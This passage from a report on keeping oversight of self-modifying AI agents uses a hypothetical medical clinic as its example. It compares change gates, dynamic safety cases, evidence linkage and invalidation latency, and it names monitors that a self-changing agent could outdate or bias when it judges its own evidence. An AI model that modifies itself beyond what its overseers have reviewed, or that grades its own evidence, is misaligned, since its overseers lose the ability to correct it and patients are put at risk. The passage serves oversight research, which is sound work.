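The four methods differ in how much they prove:

| Method | What it proves | What it only measures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Healing Harness | Nothing about future behaviour | Changes in task scores on a few replayed sessions |
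| Cai and colleagues' rule | A limit on the chance of accepting a change that doesn't raise the average score, if the theory's assumptions hold | The gains and losses on sampled tasks |
| ActGov | That no record the policy can describe breaks a stated requirement | Attacks stopped and tasks completed on two benchmarks |
| EVOLVE | Nothing | The share of flawed tools, as judged by a language model, and how well the system detects unsafe actions |

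### Assurance cases that keep up with the system

After a gate admits a change, the clinic's assurance case may still describe the agent as it was before. Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term *dynamic safety case* for a case that engineers keep current throughout a system's life, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). Weyns and colleagues described a continuous process that feeds new evidence into the case and updates the argument when necessary. UL 4600's performance indicators help keep safety cases for automated vehicles current.

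*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the idea to AI systems whose models, data and tools keep changing. Claims apply to stated versions, and each piece of evidence carries a timestamp and an automatic link to earlier versions. Developers can also argue that a new version is at least as safe as the last one, which may be easier than arguing its safety from scratch. This is risky if each comparison allows the new version to be slightly worse. Twenty changes that each raise the failure rate by half a percentage point would raise it by ten points. The clinic should therefore compare each version with the one its managers approved.

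Tying claims to components shows which evidence a change affects. For the clinic's case, the links might look like this:

| Claim | What it depends on | After a new note | After a new dosing script | After a new model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy engine refuses orders with no allergy check on file | The engine, its rules and the allergy records | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| The dose monitor prevents overdoses | The monitor and its source for the patient's weight | Stands | Expires if the monitor gets the weight from the script | Stands |
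| The agent chooses the right drug | The model, prompt, notes and tools | Expires | Expires | Expires |

The table assumes that every order still passes through the engine and the monitor. It also assumes that its second column is complete. If nobody has recorded that the monitor gets a child's weight from the agent's script, a new script will not trigger a review of the overdose claim.

Some triggers come from outside the clinic, such as a supplier's release of a new model version, which the clinic's own change records may not show. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), such a release immediately suspends the agent and discards the record of normal behaviour that its monitor uses for comparison. The agent returns only after passing a new validation, much as a doctor's approval can lapse when the software changes. To avoid delaying patients' orders, the clinic could keep the old version running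 while it tests the new one, if the supplier allows it.

Targeted tests may be enough for a contained change to a tool's settings. But if the agent changes the procedure it uses to improve itself, Pu and colleagues would also have testers examine the changes the new procedure later produces. At the clinic, if the agent changed how it chooses which lessons to write down, testing only the first lesson would not be enough.

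*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes two measures of how well an organisation keeps track of all this. One, *evidence linkage*, is whether each claim behind an action can be traced to evidence that people can inspect, to stated assumptions and to a responsible person. An auditor at the clinic could pick a medication order and ask why the managers believed the agent would choose the right drug. If the answer is a test report for last month's notes, the claim is linked to evidence, but that evidence has expired.

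A link also provides little assurance if the same agent produced the evidence and judged it sufficient. Dykstra wants a separate process to check the evidence, and warns that two models with the same prompts, tools and data sources are not really independent. This concern applies to any gate that uses a language model as evaluator or auditor.

The second measure, *invalidation latency*, is the time between a change and the system detecting that earlier evidence no longer applies. Suppose the clinic's agent writes a harmful note on Monday morning and a test reveals it on Friday evening. At 40 orders a day, the agent has by then written about 200 orders under evidence that no longer applies. A trigger that fires as soon as the harness saves the note would reduce that number to almost zero, if the agent then had to wait for a doctor's approval on each order.

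Auditors could measure the latency by making deliberate changes, such as altering a prompt or a tool's permissions, and timing the response. They would also check whether the system identifies the right claims and narrows the agent's authority where necessary. Dykstra proposes these probes but reports no results from them. Dykstra also calls keeping assurance current for self-modifying systems perhaps the hardest technical problem in the area. There seems to be no published trial of a dynamic safety case on a self-modifying agent, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

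A trial would need to count false alarms as well as delays. A system that marked every claim as expired after every note would have almost no delay, but the clinic would again have to retest everything 10,000 times a year.
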